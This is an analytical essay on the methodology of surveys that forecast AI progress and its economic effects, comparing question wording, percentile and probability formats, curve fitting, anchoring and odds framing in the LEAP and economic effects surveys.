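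Murphy defended asking about a panel, arguing that the organisers can score the answers. In 2030, people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the organisers can reward accurate forecasts. This is a reasonable argument for LEAP but a weaker one for the economic effects survey, which didn't pay for accuracy. Researchers can still use the panel's verdict to see which groups forecast well.

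Ezra Karger, who worked on both surveys, gave titotal another argument for asking about the panel's vote. Suppose Bob will insist the world is closest to the rapid scenario whatever happens. Asking him how his peers will vote separates his stubbornness from the group's judgement, and the organisers can reward him for predicting the vote correctly. Titotal replied that a single question can't separate what Bob thinks will happen from how he thinks the panel will vote. If Bob gives "rapid" a 50% chance of winning, he may think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to recognise it, or he may think the panel will choose at random.

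Titotal proposed asking respondents first for their own probabilities, then for the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice. Respondents would also estimate what percentage of the panel would agree with them if progress really were rapid. The organisers could score the answers about the panel and use the first answer as the respondent's belief. Asking the questions together would also make misreadings less likely, because respondents would see that they differ. The survey would be longer, but titotal suggested dropping one of the questions about the panel if necessary. For growth forecasts, the one to keep would be the question about the panel's most common choice.

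Karger also thought the problem had no large effect on LEAP's results, since several pieces of evidence support each of the report's five main findings. Titotal accepted that the problem didn't invalidate the rest of the report. But readers can't tell from this question how likely LEAP's experts think rapid progress is.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a clearer wording in LEAP, asking for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. This is a version of the winner question with a fixed threshold, and the median expert answered 80%. In its headline, the institute still reports that most experts expect such AI before 2100, without mentioning the panel.

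A similar simplification appears in accounts of the economic effects survey. Karger and colleagues write in their abstract that the median respondent in each group expects substantial advances in AI by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a blogger who summarised the study, also reports that all groups expect them. The simplification does little harm here, because the average economist gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61% chance of winning, and plausible doubts about the panel would change that by only a few points. The 10% for the rapid scenario is much more sensitive to such doubts.

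### Why the two surveys give different weights

LEAP repeated the scenario question in a wave that ran from 9 February to 2 March 2026. The table compares these answers with those from the economic effects survey. It gives each group's median, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Group | Slow, economic effects survey | Slow, LEAP | Rapid, economic effects survey | Rapid, LEAP |
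|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% (17–60%) | 25% (15–40%) | 10% (7–20%) | 20% (10–30%) |
| AI experts | 30% (17–60%) | 20% (10–30%) | 15% (5–20%) | 23% (12–30%) |
| Superforecasters | 41% (30–66%) | 26% (15–34%) | 10% (5–15%) | 15% (10–28%) |
| General public | 30% (20–60%) | 28% (20–35%) | 19% (5–25%) | 20% (15–29%) |

The median economist's figure for the rapid scenario is twice as high in LEAP. Karger and colleagues suggest the samples or the dates could explain the differences. They don't mention wording as an explanation, and they describe LEAP's wave as an abridged version of their own survey, which suggests it used the winner question. However, their comparison doesn't give the wording of LEAP's question, so LEAP may have kept the share question from its first wave.

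The spread of the answers gives some reason to suspect this. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the slow scenario will win, and expects 55% of the panel to choose it if it wins and 25% if it loses. She would answer 80% if asked for the chance that it wins, but 49% if asked what share of the panel will choose it. Predicting shares therefore tends to pull confident answers towards the middle. In every group, the middle half of answers about the slow scenario covers a narrower range in LEAP than in the other survey. Even the public's answers are much closer together in LEAP, although the public's medians are nearly the same in both surveys. But LEAP's panellists had also seen the scenarios before, and practice or memory of earlier results could also have narrowed the range.

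The survey dates probably explain less of the difference than they seem to. Experts did come to expect more from AI during this period, but if that were the whole explanation, the summer 2025 figure should have been the lowest. Instead, LEAP's experts gave an average of 23% for "rapid" that summer, before the economic effects survey began, compared with 14% for economists and 16% for AI experts in the later survey. The remaining explanations are the wording of the summer question and the people in the sample. LEAP's economists were recruited for their work on AI, while Karger's team also invited growth specialists and well-known economists from other fields, who may expect slower progress.

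The wording and the sample could each account for much of the gap, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. The organisers could measure the effect of the wording by randomly giving half of LEAP's panel the winner question and the other half the share question in the same wave.

### How much the weights change growth forecasts

In the economic effects survey, respondents forecast growth under the rapid scenario as they understood it, but the weight available for averaging their forecasts is the chance they gave that a panel would choose that scenario. If a respondent expects the panel to call progress rapid more readily than she would, her forecast for the rapid scenario gets too much weight in the average.

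The size of the error depends on how much faster she expects growth to be under rapid progress. Raising the weight on the rapid scenario by 10 percentage points raises the average by a tenth of the difference between growth in that scenario and growth in the others. The table raises the rapid weight from 10% to 20% and shrinks the slow and moderate weights, initially 40% and 50%, in proportion.

| Forecasts used | Average with 10% on rapid | Average with 20% on rapid |
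|---|---|---|
| Economists' medians, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Economists' medians, 2045–2049 | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| AI experts' medians, 2045–2049 | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Invented forecaster: 20% growth if rapid, 2.3% otherwise | 4.1% | 5.8% |

For economists, doubling the weight adds only about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, though that would make the economy about 2.5% larger after 25 years. For someone who expects a boom, it adds 1.8 points.

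The weights matter more for the chance of unusually fast growth. The median economist gives a 10% chance that growth will exceed 7% a year in 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario. If she gives a 1% chance when that scenario doesn't occur, raising its weight from 10% to 20% increases her overall chance from 1.9% to 2.8%, or by almost half.

Karger's team also used these weights to calculate the growth each person expects if progress isn't rapid. Suppose someone expects average growth of 4% overall and 20% under rapid progress, which she thinks is 10% likely. She must then expect 2.2% without rapid progress. If she reports a 20% chance of rapid progress because she thinks the panel will be too quick to choose "rapid", the calculation gives 0% instead, and she appears to expect no growth unless AI advances rapidly. For an economist who forecasts 2.5% overall and 3.3% under rapid progress, reporting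 a 20% chance instead of 10% lowers the result only from 2.4% to 2.3%.

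## Do probabilities and percentiles give the same picture?

Survey organisers can ask in two ways how likely people think fast growth is. They can fix a growth rate and ask for the chance of exceeding it, such as the chance that growth will exceed 10% a year, which is called a threshold probability. Or they can fix a probability and ask for the growth rate that goes with it, as Karger and colleagues did when they asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Each answer is one point on the curve that describes a respondent's beliefs, and enough answers in either format would trace the whole curve. But surveys usually collect only about three points, and people's answers in the two formats don't always lie on the same curve.

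### One belief in both formats

Take a forecaster who sees a 92% chance that growth will be 2% and an 8% chance that AI will push it to 15%. Her answers would be:

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2% |
| 50th percentile | 2% |
| 90th percentile | 2% |
| Mean | 3.0% |
| Chance that growth exceeds 10% | 8% |
| Chance that growth exceeds 20% | 0% |

Her three percentiles are the same as those of someone who is certain of 2% growth. The boom raises her mean by one percentage point but doesn't affect the percentiles, because the highest is the 90th and the boom occupies only the top 8% of her distribution.

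Small differences in belief can also cause large differences in percentiles. If she raised the chance of a boom from 9% to 11%, her 90th percentile would jump from 2% to 15%, while her threshold probability would rise by only two points. This could easily happen with AI, since the median economist in the economic effects survey gave the rapid scenario a 10% chance. Two economists who both expect a boom under that scenario could report very different 90th percentiles if they disagree slightly about how likely the scenario is.

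Threshold probabilities have a different weakness, because they depend on which threshold the organisers choose. The forecaster would give the same 8% for growth above 10% whether she expected the boom to bring 11% or 40%. If the organisers asked only about growth above 20%, they would miss her boom. With percentiles, respondents supply the growth rates, so the organisers don't need to know beforehand which rates matter.

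The economic effects survey partly avoids the problem with percentiles by asking for them again under the rapid scenario. If the forecaster gives that scenario a 14% chance and thinks a boom could happen only there, the boom has a 57% chance within the scenario, and her median growth forecast under the scenario is 15%. If someone gives the scenario a 10% chance and nothing else could raise growth as far, her 90th percentile under the scenario is roughly the 99th percentile of her overall forecast.

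### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of dates provide the clearest evidence that the format changes answers. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A randomly chosen half of the respondents estimated the chance that machines would reach this point within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

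The chance reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group's combined forecast and after 34 years in the fixed-years group's. Respondents answered an average of 96% of the questions they saw, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, so it is unlikely that different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups.

The gap is also visible before any statistical processing. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median raw answers, including those to a separate question about automating all occupations:

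| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

For all tasks, the median researcher in one group thought the chance would reach 50% in 20 years, while the median researcher in the other group put it at 30% by then.

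*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a gap of similar size in an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, from 2019. Respondents given fixed probabilities had timelines 57% shorter than those given fixed years. The question format was the only significant predictor of timeline length in a statistical model that also included respondents' demographic characteristics.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. Their headline date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057. Some of the 2023 forecasts have already turned out to be too late. The surveyed researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, for example, and it has already solved some. This slightly favours the format that produced earlier dates, but a single milestone can't show which format is more accurate,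 and an error of more than 20 years suggests that both were far off.

The experiment is a good reason not to treat answers in the two formats as interchangeable, but it doesn't provide a correction factor for growth forecasts. A question about the chance of 15% growth fixes the outcome, just as the fixed-years questions did, and those questions drew lower probabilities. By analogy, threshold questions might make fast growth look less likely than percentiles do. But the gap may depend on which years the researchers saw. The experiment also involved an event that nearly everyone expects eventually, while most economists consider a growth boom improbable.

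### Tasks and occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date much further than changing the format did. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. The combined forecast of the 774 who answered the question about occupations reached it in 2116, 69 years later. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

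The two questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation. They may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not tasks.

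Another possibility is that respondents forecast when employers would actually replace people, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." At least one later publication, a review of the field titled *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), makes this mistake by describing the forecast for occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists can read the question this way, some of the researchers who answered it in a few minutes probably did too.

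The gap has since narrowed a little, to 56 years, in a fourth survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the analysis covers 1,580 researchers, whose forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. AI Impacts still can't explain the difference.

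The economic effects survey's second window, 2045–2049, falls between these dates. An economist who forecasts growth using the date for tasks would expect machines to be able to do all human work before the window opens, while one using the date for occupations would expect this half a century after it closes. Adamczewski found that the earlier date gets far more publicity. He recommends combining the two sets of answers, which in his analysis of the 2023 data gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Combining them prevents people from picking whichever date suits them, but it also averages the answers to two questions that respondents may have understood very differently.

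### The chance of 15% growth

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a threshold question about GDP in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants, including superforecasters and subject experts, estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year before a given deadline.

Answers to that question can't be compared directly with the percentiles from the economic effects survey. Karger's team asked about average US growth over five years, whereas the tournament question was about the world and counted a single exceptional year (which makes a high answer more likely, for reasons given in the section on time horizons).

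Even for the same economy and years, percentiles would only give an upper limit on the probability of growth above a threshold. Three-quarters of the economists in the economic effects survey gave an unconditional 90th percentile of 6.9% or less for 2045–2049. Each of them therefore sees at most a 10% chance of growth above 6.9%, and so at most a 10% chance of growth above 15%. The probability they would give for growth above 15% could be 9% or practically zero, which is a big difference for anyone worried about explosive growth.

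The Forecasting Research Institute combined the two formats in LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence. Experts first gave the probability that most of the panel would recognise such AI before 2100, then the year in which they expected this to happen, if it did. The median answers were 80% and 2050.

The year is easy to misread. An expert who gave both of those answers, and meant 2050 as her median, sees a 40% chance of such AI by 2050 (half of 80%) and doesn't see an even chance until later. If the organisers had asked when she sees an even chance, as Grace's team did in the fixed-probabilities format, she would have named a later year without having changed her mind.

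The same mixture would work well for growth. Organisers could ask for the chance that growth will average more than 10%, and then how fast the economy would grow in that case. The forecaster at the start of this section would answer 8% and 15%. Those two numbers and her ordinary median of 2% describe her belief almost completely.

### Which format gets better answers?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. The range from her 10th to her 90th percentile should contain the true value 80% of the time. Researchers can't yet check this for growth in 2030 or 2050, but psychologists have tested both formats on questions with known answers.

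In 2008, Ali Abbas and colleagues published an experiment that compared asking people for the probabilities of fixed values with asking for the values at fixed probabilities. The first format worked slightly but consistently better. People contradicted themselves less often, gave more accurate estimates and finished a little faster, and most preferred it. However, the experimenters could choose sensible values to ask about. Survey organisers who ask about growth after rapid AI progress don't know whether the useful values are 3%, 5% and 7% or 5%, 15% and 30%, and the values they choose may influence the answers.

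In a 2004 paper, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people factual questions, such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, and had them give ranges that should contain the answer at a stated level of confidence. The ranges contained the answer much less often than that level implied. In some cases, they were only 40% as wide as good calibration required. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers and said how sure they were.

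If economists' forecasts were as overconfident as the worst of those ranges, the correct ranges would be two and a half times as wide. In the first window, the median economist's 10th and 90th percentiles are 1.0% and 4.0%, so the range would grow from three points to 7.5, which is far too wide for the average growth of a large, stable economy over five years. Economists also saw a chart of past growth, which shows how much the rate usually varies, while someone guessing the date of a balloon flight has no similar guide. The chart is less helpful for the rapid scenario, so overconfidence is more plausible there.

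Soll and Klayman also found that people gave better ranges when they estimated the low and high ends separately, and even better ones when they also estimated the middle. The economic effects survey asked for all three as separate percentiles. Its organisers could have used test questions to check for remaining overconfidence, as Rennert's team did in its interviews with growth experts.

### From three percentiles to a curve

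To estimate the chance of any growth rate that respondents didn't mention, analysts have to draw a curve through the percentiles. Karger and colleagues fitted a normal curve, which has two adjustable numbers, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Its percentiles are

$$q_{10} = \mu - 1.28\sigma, \qquad q_{50} = \mu, \qquad q_{90} = \mu + 1.28\sigma$$

so the 10th and 90th percentiles must be equally far from the median. Respondents' answers often aren't. For the rapid scenario in 2045–2049, the economists' median percentiles are 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%, with a gap of 2.5 points below the middle and 3.5 points above it.

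Suppose a single economist gave those three answers. The normal curve that comes closest to them (by least squares) has a mean of 3.8% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A lopsided curve, such as a shifted lognormal, can match all three answers exactly. The two curves look much alike in the middle but imply very different chances of a boom:

| | Normal curve | Lopsided curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.8% | 1.0% |
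| 50th percentile | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| 90th percentile | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Chance of growth above 10% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Chance of growth above 15% | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,400 |

The values in the bottom two rows come almost entirely from the analyst's choice of curve, since the economist gave neither of them. Any estimate of the chance of explosive growth based on the survey's percentiles therefore mostly reflects a statistical assumption.

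Date forecasts have the same problem. Grace's team fitted a gamma curve, which also has two adjustable numbers, to each researcher's three answers. Adamczewski found that one researcher had given a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three answers, and the combined forecast hardly changed. Fitting errors matter less in the middle of a combined forecast, where many people's curves overlap, than in the tails, where a few people's curves determine the result.

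### Combining the respondents

Karger's team combined the economists' percentiles in two ways. For its main results, it took the median of their 10th percentiles and did the same for the 50th and 90th. It also averaged the economists' fitted curves into a pooled distribution.

A hypothetical panel of three economists illustrates the difference. Their median forecasts are 2%, 3% and 7%. Each forecast is a normal distribution, with the 10th percentile one percentage point below the median and the 90th one point above it.

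| | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| First economist | 1% | 3% |
| Second economist | 2% | 4% |
| Third economist | 6% | 8% |
| Median of the percentiles | 2% | 4% |
| Pooled distribution | 1.5% | 7.4% |

The medians describe a typical economist, who is fairly sure of her forecast. The pooled distribution is much wider because it includes the possibility that the third economist is right. If that economist had expected 20% instead of 7%, the medians would be the same.

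The real economists disagree less than these three, so the two methods give more similar results:

| Economists' forecasts | Median of the percentiles | Pooled distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, 2025–2029: 10th percentile | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Unconditional, 2025–2029: 90th percentile | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Rapid scenario, 2025–2029: 10th percentile | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Rapid scenario, 2025–2029: 90th percentile | 5.5% | 6.4% |
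| Rapid scenario, 2045–2049: 90th percentile | 7.0% | 8.4% |

Both figures in the last row are correct, but they measure different things. The typical economist sees a 10% chance that growth will exceed 7.0%. If you picked an economist at random and adopted their forecast, you would, on average, see a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%. The second figure is higher because a minority of economists gave high forecasts, with a quarter putting their 90th percentile at 10% or more.

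Statisticians disagree about which method gives more accurate forecasts. Karger and colleagues cite research by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler in favour of combining percentiles, and a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging well-calibrated distributions produces a badly calibrated one. If every economist's range is already as wide as it should be, the averaged distribution is too wide because it also includes the disagreement between them. But if economists' own ranges are too narrow, as Soll and Klayman's results suggest they might be, the extra width could make the averaged distribution more accurate.

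Organisers could also average the percentiles instead of taking medians, but a few extreme answers can distort an average. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for how many years until AI would be 90% likely to do all tasks was 50, while the average was about 457,000.

Threshold probabilities are easier to average because they can't exceed 100%, but the averaging method still affects the result. If nine economists see a 1% chance of growth above 15% and a tenth sees a 50% chance, the median is 1% and the average is 5.9%. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root, which here gives 1.6%. Adamczewski explains that this method is more sensitive to the difference between forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, which barely affects an ordinary average. He advises using it only if the extreme forecasts deserve to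 be taken at face value. It also fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%.

### What the 10% cap hides

The cap that Karger's team put on the pooled distributions moves any probability of growth above 10% to exactly 10%.

For the forecaster who gives a boom an 8% chance and expects it to bring 15% growth, the cap counts that growth as 10%. This lowers her mean from 3.0% to 2.6% and her standard deviation from 3.5 to 2.2 points. If she expected 30% growth in a boom, her uncapped mean would be 4.2% and her standard deviation 7.6 points, but her capped results would be the same as before.

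The cap doesn't affect the survey's headline medians or the economists' pooled 90th percentile, which is below the cap at 8.4%. It has a large effect on the AI experts' pooled 90th percentile, which reaches 10% in both windows and would be higher without the cap. For the rapid scenario in 2045–2049, a quarter of the AI experts gave a 90th percentile of about 16% or more.

As a result, the capped figures make AI experts look more certain than economists about growth under that scenario, with a pooled standard deviation of 2.5 points compared with 2.7 for economists. But the typical AI expert gave a wider range (2.3% to 9.3%) than the typical economist (1.0% to 7.0%), and AI experts disagreed more with one another. Without the cap, AI experts would almost certainly have the larger standard deviation.

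### Why LEAP's ranges were wider

LEAP's February 2026 wave asked for the same percentiles as the economic effects survey, and the medians for 2025–2029 were almost identical. But the outer percentiles were further apart. The median member of the public gave a 90th percentile of 5.2% in LEAP and 3.9% in the economic effects survey. This table shows the distance between the median 10th and the median 90th percentile in the unconditional forecasts:

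| Group | 2025–2029, economic effects survey | 2025–2029, LEAP | 2045–2049, economic effects survey | 2045–2049, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.0 points | 4.4 points | 4.6 points | 4.8 points |
| AI experts | 3.2 points | 4.6 points | 4.1 points | 5.2 points |
| Superforecasters | 3.0 points | 3.4 points | 4.0 points | 4.2 points |
| General public | 2.9 points | 4.7 points | 4.0 points | 5.2 points |

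Differences of this size matter for estimates of unusual growth. For the first window, the public's medians are similar, at 2.4% in the economic effects survey and 2.5% in LEAP. But normal curves fitted to the public's median percentiles give a 1% chance of growth above 5% in the economic effects survey and an 11% chance in LEAP.

The date of the survey can't explain the wider ranges. LEAP's respondents generally answered later, when more than a year of the first window had passed. They had less left to predict, so they should have given narrower ranges.

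Higher expectations of AI don't explain the wider ranges well either. LEAP's experts gave the rapid scenario more weight, which could have raised their 90th percentiles. But the public gave it nearly the same weight in both surveys, and its range widened the most. The median 10th percentile was also lower in LEAP for every group except superforecasters. The public's, for example, was 0.5% in LEAP, compared with 1.0% in the economic effects survey.

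The consistency checks in the economic effects survey may have narrowed its results. Karger's team dropped some forecasts that failed the checks, and its comparison with LEAP includes first-window GDP forecasts from only 295 of the 401 members of the public. LEAP's figures include all 706. If people with inconsistent forecasts also tended to give wide ranges, dropping their forecasts would have had this effect.

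The absence of 106 people could explain almost all of the gap in the public's 90th percentile, but only if every one of them would have given a high figure. In that case, the median would have been roughly 5.1%, by interpolation from the published quartiles. Karger's team reports that its checks changed the results little. Only 3 of the 69 economists were removed from this comparison, and the economists' range was still 1.4 points wider in LEAP.

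Practice is a more promising explanation. LEAP's panellists answer forecasting questions every month, and some may have learned to allow for more uncertainty. Superforecasters had plenty of practice before either survey, and their ranges for the first window differ by only 0.4 points between the two.

However, practice should have widened the ranges for both windows, and the economists' range for 2045–2049 is only 0.2 points wider in LEAP than in the economic effects survey. Between the two windows, which are twenty years apart, their range grows only from 4.4 to 4.8 points in LEAP, but by half in the economic effects survey, from 3.0 to 4.6 points. Perhaps people who answered LEAP's shorter questionnaire put a similar margin around each median, while those who spent a working day on the full version thought harder about how much less they knew about the 2040s. If so, LEAP's wider ranges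 for the 2020s reflect haste rather than better judgement.

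## Do reference figures and answer options pull forecasts towards them?

Respondents to the economic effects survey entered their GDP forecasts beside a chart of past US growth, and the question text used real growth figures as an example. Such figures help people who don't follow the statistics, but they can also cause anchoring, in which respondents' answers shift towards a number or description they have been shown. Answer options may have a similar effect. Someone offered three ranges for high growth and one for low growth may put more probability on high growth than they otherwise would.

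### The figures beside the questions

Most of the survey's forecasting questions came with a chart and a numerical example. For the question about AI scenarios, Karger's team instead told respondents how LEAP's experts had answered in June 2025. This table sets some of the figures beside the answers:

| Question | Figures that respondents saw | Answers (unconditional) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Chart ending at 2.4% for 2020–2024; example of 2.5% and 2.9%, annualised to 2.70% | Medians of 2.4–2.5% for 2025–2029 |
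| TFP growth | Chart; example of 3.8% and −1.1%, annualised to 1.32% | Medians for 2025–2029: economists 1.2%, superforecasters 1.0% |
| Labour force participation | Chart; example of 62.4% and 62.5% | Economists' medians: 61.0% in 2030, 58.3% in 2050 |
| AI scenario | LEAP's averages: slow 29.8%, moderate 47.9%, rapid 22.3% | Economists' averages: slow 38.6%, moderate 47.4%, rapid 14.0% |

The median GDP forecasts for the first window almost exactly match the last value on the chart. Everyone saw the same chart, so nobody knows what respondents would have forecast without it. The match looks like anchoring, but most economists know roughly how fast the US has been growing, and many would have forecast about 2.5% anyway, which is a sensible forecast for a large economy over five years.

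Official forecasts for the medium run are lower, at about 2.0%, and readers may take the half-point difference as the growth economists expect from AI. If the chart drew people towards the recent growth rate, some of that difference is unrelated to AI.

The survey's other questions offer some clues. The worked example for TFP gave 1.32%, well above the recent rate of 0.97%. Superforecasters' median forecast was 1.0% in both windows, so they seem to have followed the recent rate and ignored the example. The economists' 1.2% lies between the two figures and could reflect either one, or an expected boost from AI. Labour productivity would provide a clearer test, because its example used a poorly chosen pair of years and gave −0.26%. An economist influenced by that figure would probably forecast productivity growth too low to fit her GDP forecast.

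Economists moved away from the recent figures when they had a reason to. They expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 58.3% in 2050. But participation has been falling since about 2000, so anyone who extended the line on the chart would also have forecast a decline.

Under the rapid scenario, every group forecast growth well above 2.4% with the same chart in view. That doesn't rule out anchoring either, because people may start from the number in front of them and stop adjusting too soon. Suppose respondents cover only 80% of the distance between 2.4% and what they really believe (the 80% is invented):

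| Belief | Answer |
|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 20.0% | 16.5% |

The chart would then barely affect ordinary forecasts, but it would take several points off a forecast of explosive growth.

To measure the effect, the organisers could show the chart to a random half of respondents and separately vary the example. An equally accurate example would have been US growth from 2020 to 2022, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic and grew by about 6% one year and 2.5% the next, or 4.2% annualised. If people who saw that example forecast faster growth than people who saw the original, the example would have caused the difference.

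With about 65 economists, though, the medians of the two halves would have to differ by roughly 0.8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The effect of concern is half a point or less, so the comparison could easily miss it.

### Should respondents see the history?

The main argument for showing a chart is that past averages are often the best starting point for a forecast. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues write in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that risk analysts commonly estimate a risk from how often the bad outcome has occurred in a well-defined set of cases. An American's yearly risk of dying in a flood, for example, is about 1 in 8 million. But many important risks have no such set, perhaps because nothing like them has ever happened.

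The organisers used the same chart of past growth for the unconditional forecast for 2025–2029 and for the forecast for the late 2040s in a scenario where AI has overtaken the best human experts. The chart should improve the first forecast, because average US growth over five years has plenty of precedents. It is much less informative about the second, because that scenario has no precedent.

A chart also gives all respondents the same figures to start from. Without one, a member of the public might recall a quarterly growth figure from the news, which can be several percentage points away from the yearly average. Differences between groups' forecasts would then partly reflect who remembers GDP statistics.

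A respondent with no firm view of the 2040s may read a chart of past growth as a hint that the organisers expect more of the same. Organisers also have to choose how much history to show. US growth averaged 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973, so 4% would look ordinary on a chart starting in 1950 and remarkable on one starting in 2005. Karger's team plotted five-year averages, which are the right comparison for a question about five-year growth. Annual figures would have varied more and might have led respondents to give wider ranges.

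I think the best compromise is to ask for a forecast first, then show the chart and let respondents revise. The revisions would probably understate the chart's effect, but the organisers would have one set of forecasts made without it.

Organisers can also show respondents other people's forecasts. When Karger's team asked what share of US electricity AI would use, it cited one report's forecast that all data centres would use 6.7–12% by 2028 and another's that they would use 4.6–9.1% in 2030. The GDP question included no such forecasts. If it had quoted the official forecasts of about 2%, the medians might have been lower, which would have made economists seem to expect a smaller effect from AI.

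Ezra Karger has argued for giving people reference forecasts in public debate. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview about a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, he said that policy disagreements are harder to discuss without a set of probabilities to start from. With one, people can say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters, and why. But published forecasts also reach the next survey's respondents, whose answers are then no longer independent of those forecasts.

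LEAP's figures had another problem in the economic effects survey, because they were predicted shares of a panel's vote, while respondents had to give each scenario's chance of winning that vote. Someone who accepted LEAP's figures would expect "moderate" to lead "slow" by 18 points. Even if she put a standard deviation of 15 points on that lead, she should give "moderate" about an 89% chance of beating "slow".

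The average economist gave "moderate" a 47.4% chance of winning, almost the same as the 47.9% share from LEAP shown on the screen. Some economists may have treated LEAP's shares as probabilities, but they didn't simply copy them. They gave "slow" nine points more and "rapid" eight points less than LEAP's experts had. The public stayed closer to LEAP's shares, with medians of 30% for "slow" and 19% for "rapid". The public may have anchored on those shares or just agreed with LEAP's experts.

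### Percentages, odds and very small chances

Reference figures and answer formats can have far larger effects on estimates of very small chances. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on its existential risk tournament gives an extreme example from a public survey on human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percent and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, which is 750,000 times lower. The 5% came from 912 college graduates, whose median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

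The odds came from a follow-up survey of the same sample. The institute first gave people ten examples of known chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

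Two of the four possible combinations of format and examples are missing:

| | Without examples | With examples, some very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | not tested |
| Answer as 1 in X | not tested | 1 in 15 million |

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers disagreed about whether the answer format or the examples had more effect on the result. One thought the format did, because people usually see percentages for events with a reasonable chance of happening, such as a party winning an election, and odds for lotteries. A chance of 0.1% therefore sounds low and 1 in 1,000 sounds high, though they are equal. Another reader expected the rare examples to have the larger effect and proposed swapping the examples between the two formats. One group would answer in percentages after learning that death by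 lightning has a 0.0003% chance, and another would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five. That experiment would nearly supply the two missing combinations of format and examples.

Another difference is that the follow-up's respondents had already answered once. They may have taken being asked again, with a list of rare events, as a sign that their first answer was too high.

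Some respondents may also have misread the odds format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a larger chance than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who made the same mistake would enter a large X in "1 in X" to express a large risk.

The two surveys' results are much closer for relative risk than for absolute risk. The median for AI-caused extinction was 40% of the median for all extinction in the first survey and 50% in the second. Respondents seem to have had a fairly stable idea of AI's share of the risk, but hardly any idea of what probability to give the total risk.

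The rare examples may well have pushed the public's answers too low, so 1 in 15 million is not a reliable correction. According to 80,000 Hours, both experts and superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. That is 600 times the public's figure for all causes together.

The tournament forecasts also suggest that experienced people will give answers below 1% even when asked for percentages. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity below the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, expected the format to matter less in the tournament than among the public, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that the public's gap between formats is so large that even a much smaller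 effect could matter. If odds lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000, they would be much less sensitive to the format than the public, but their forecasts would still be unusable.

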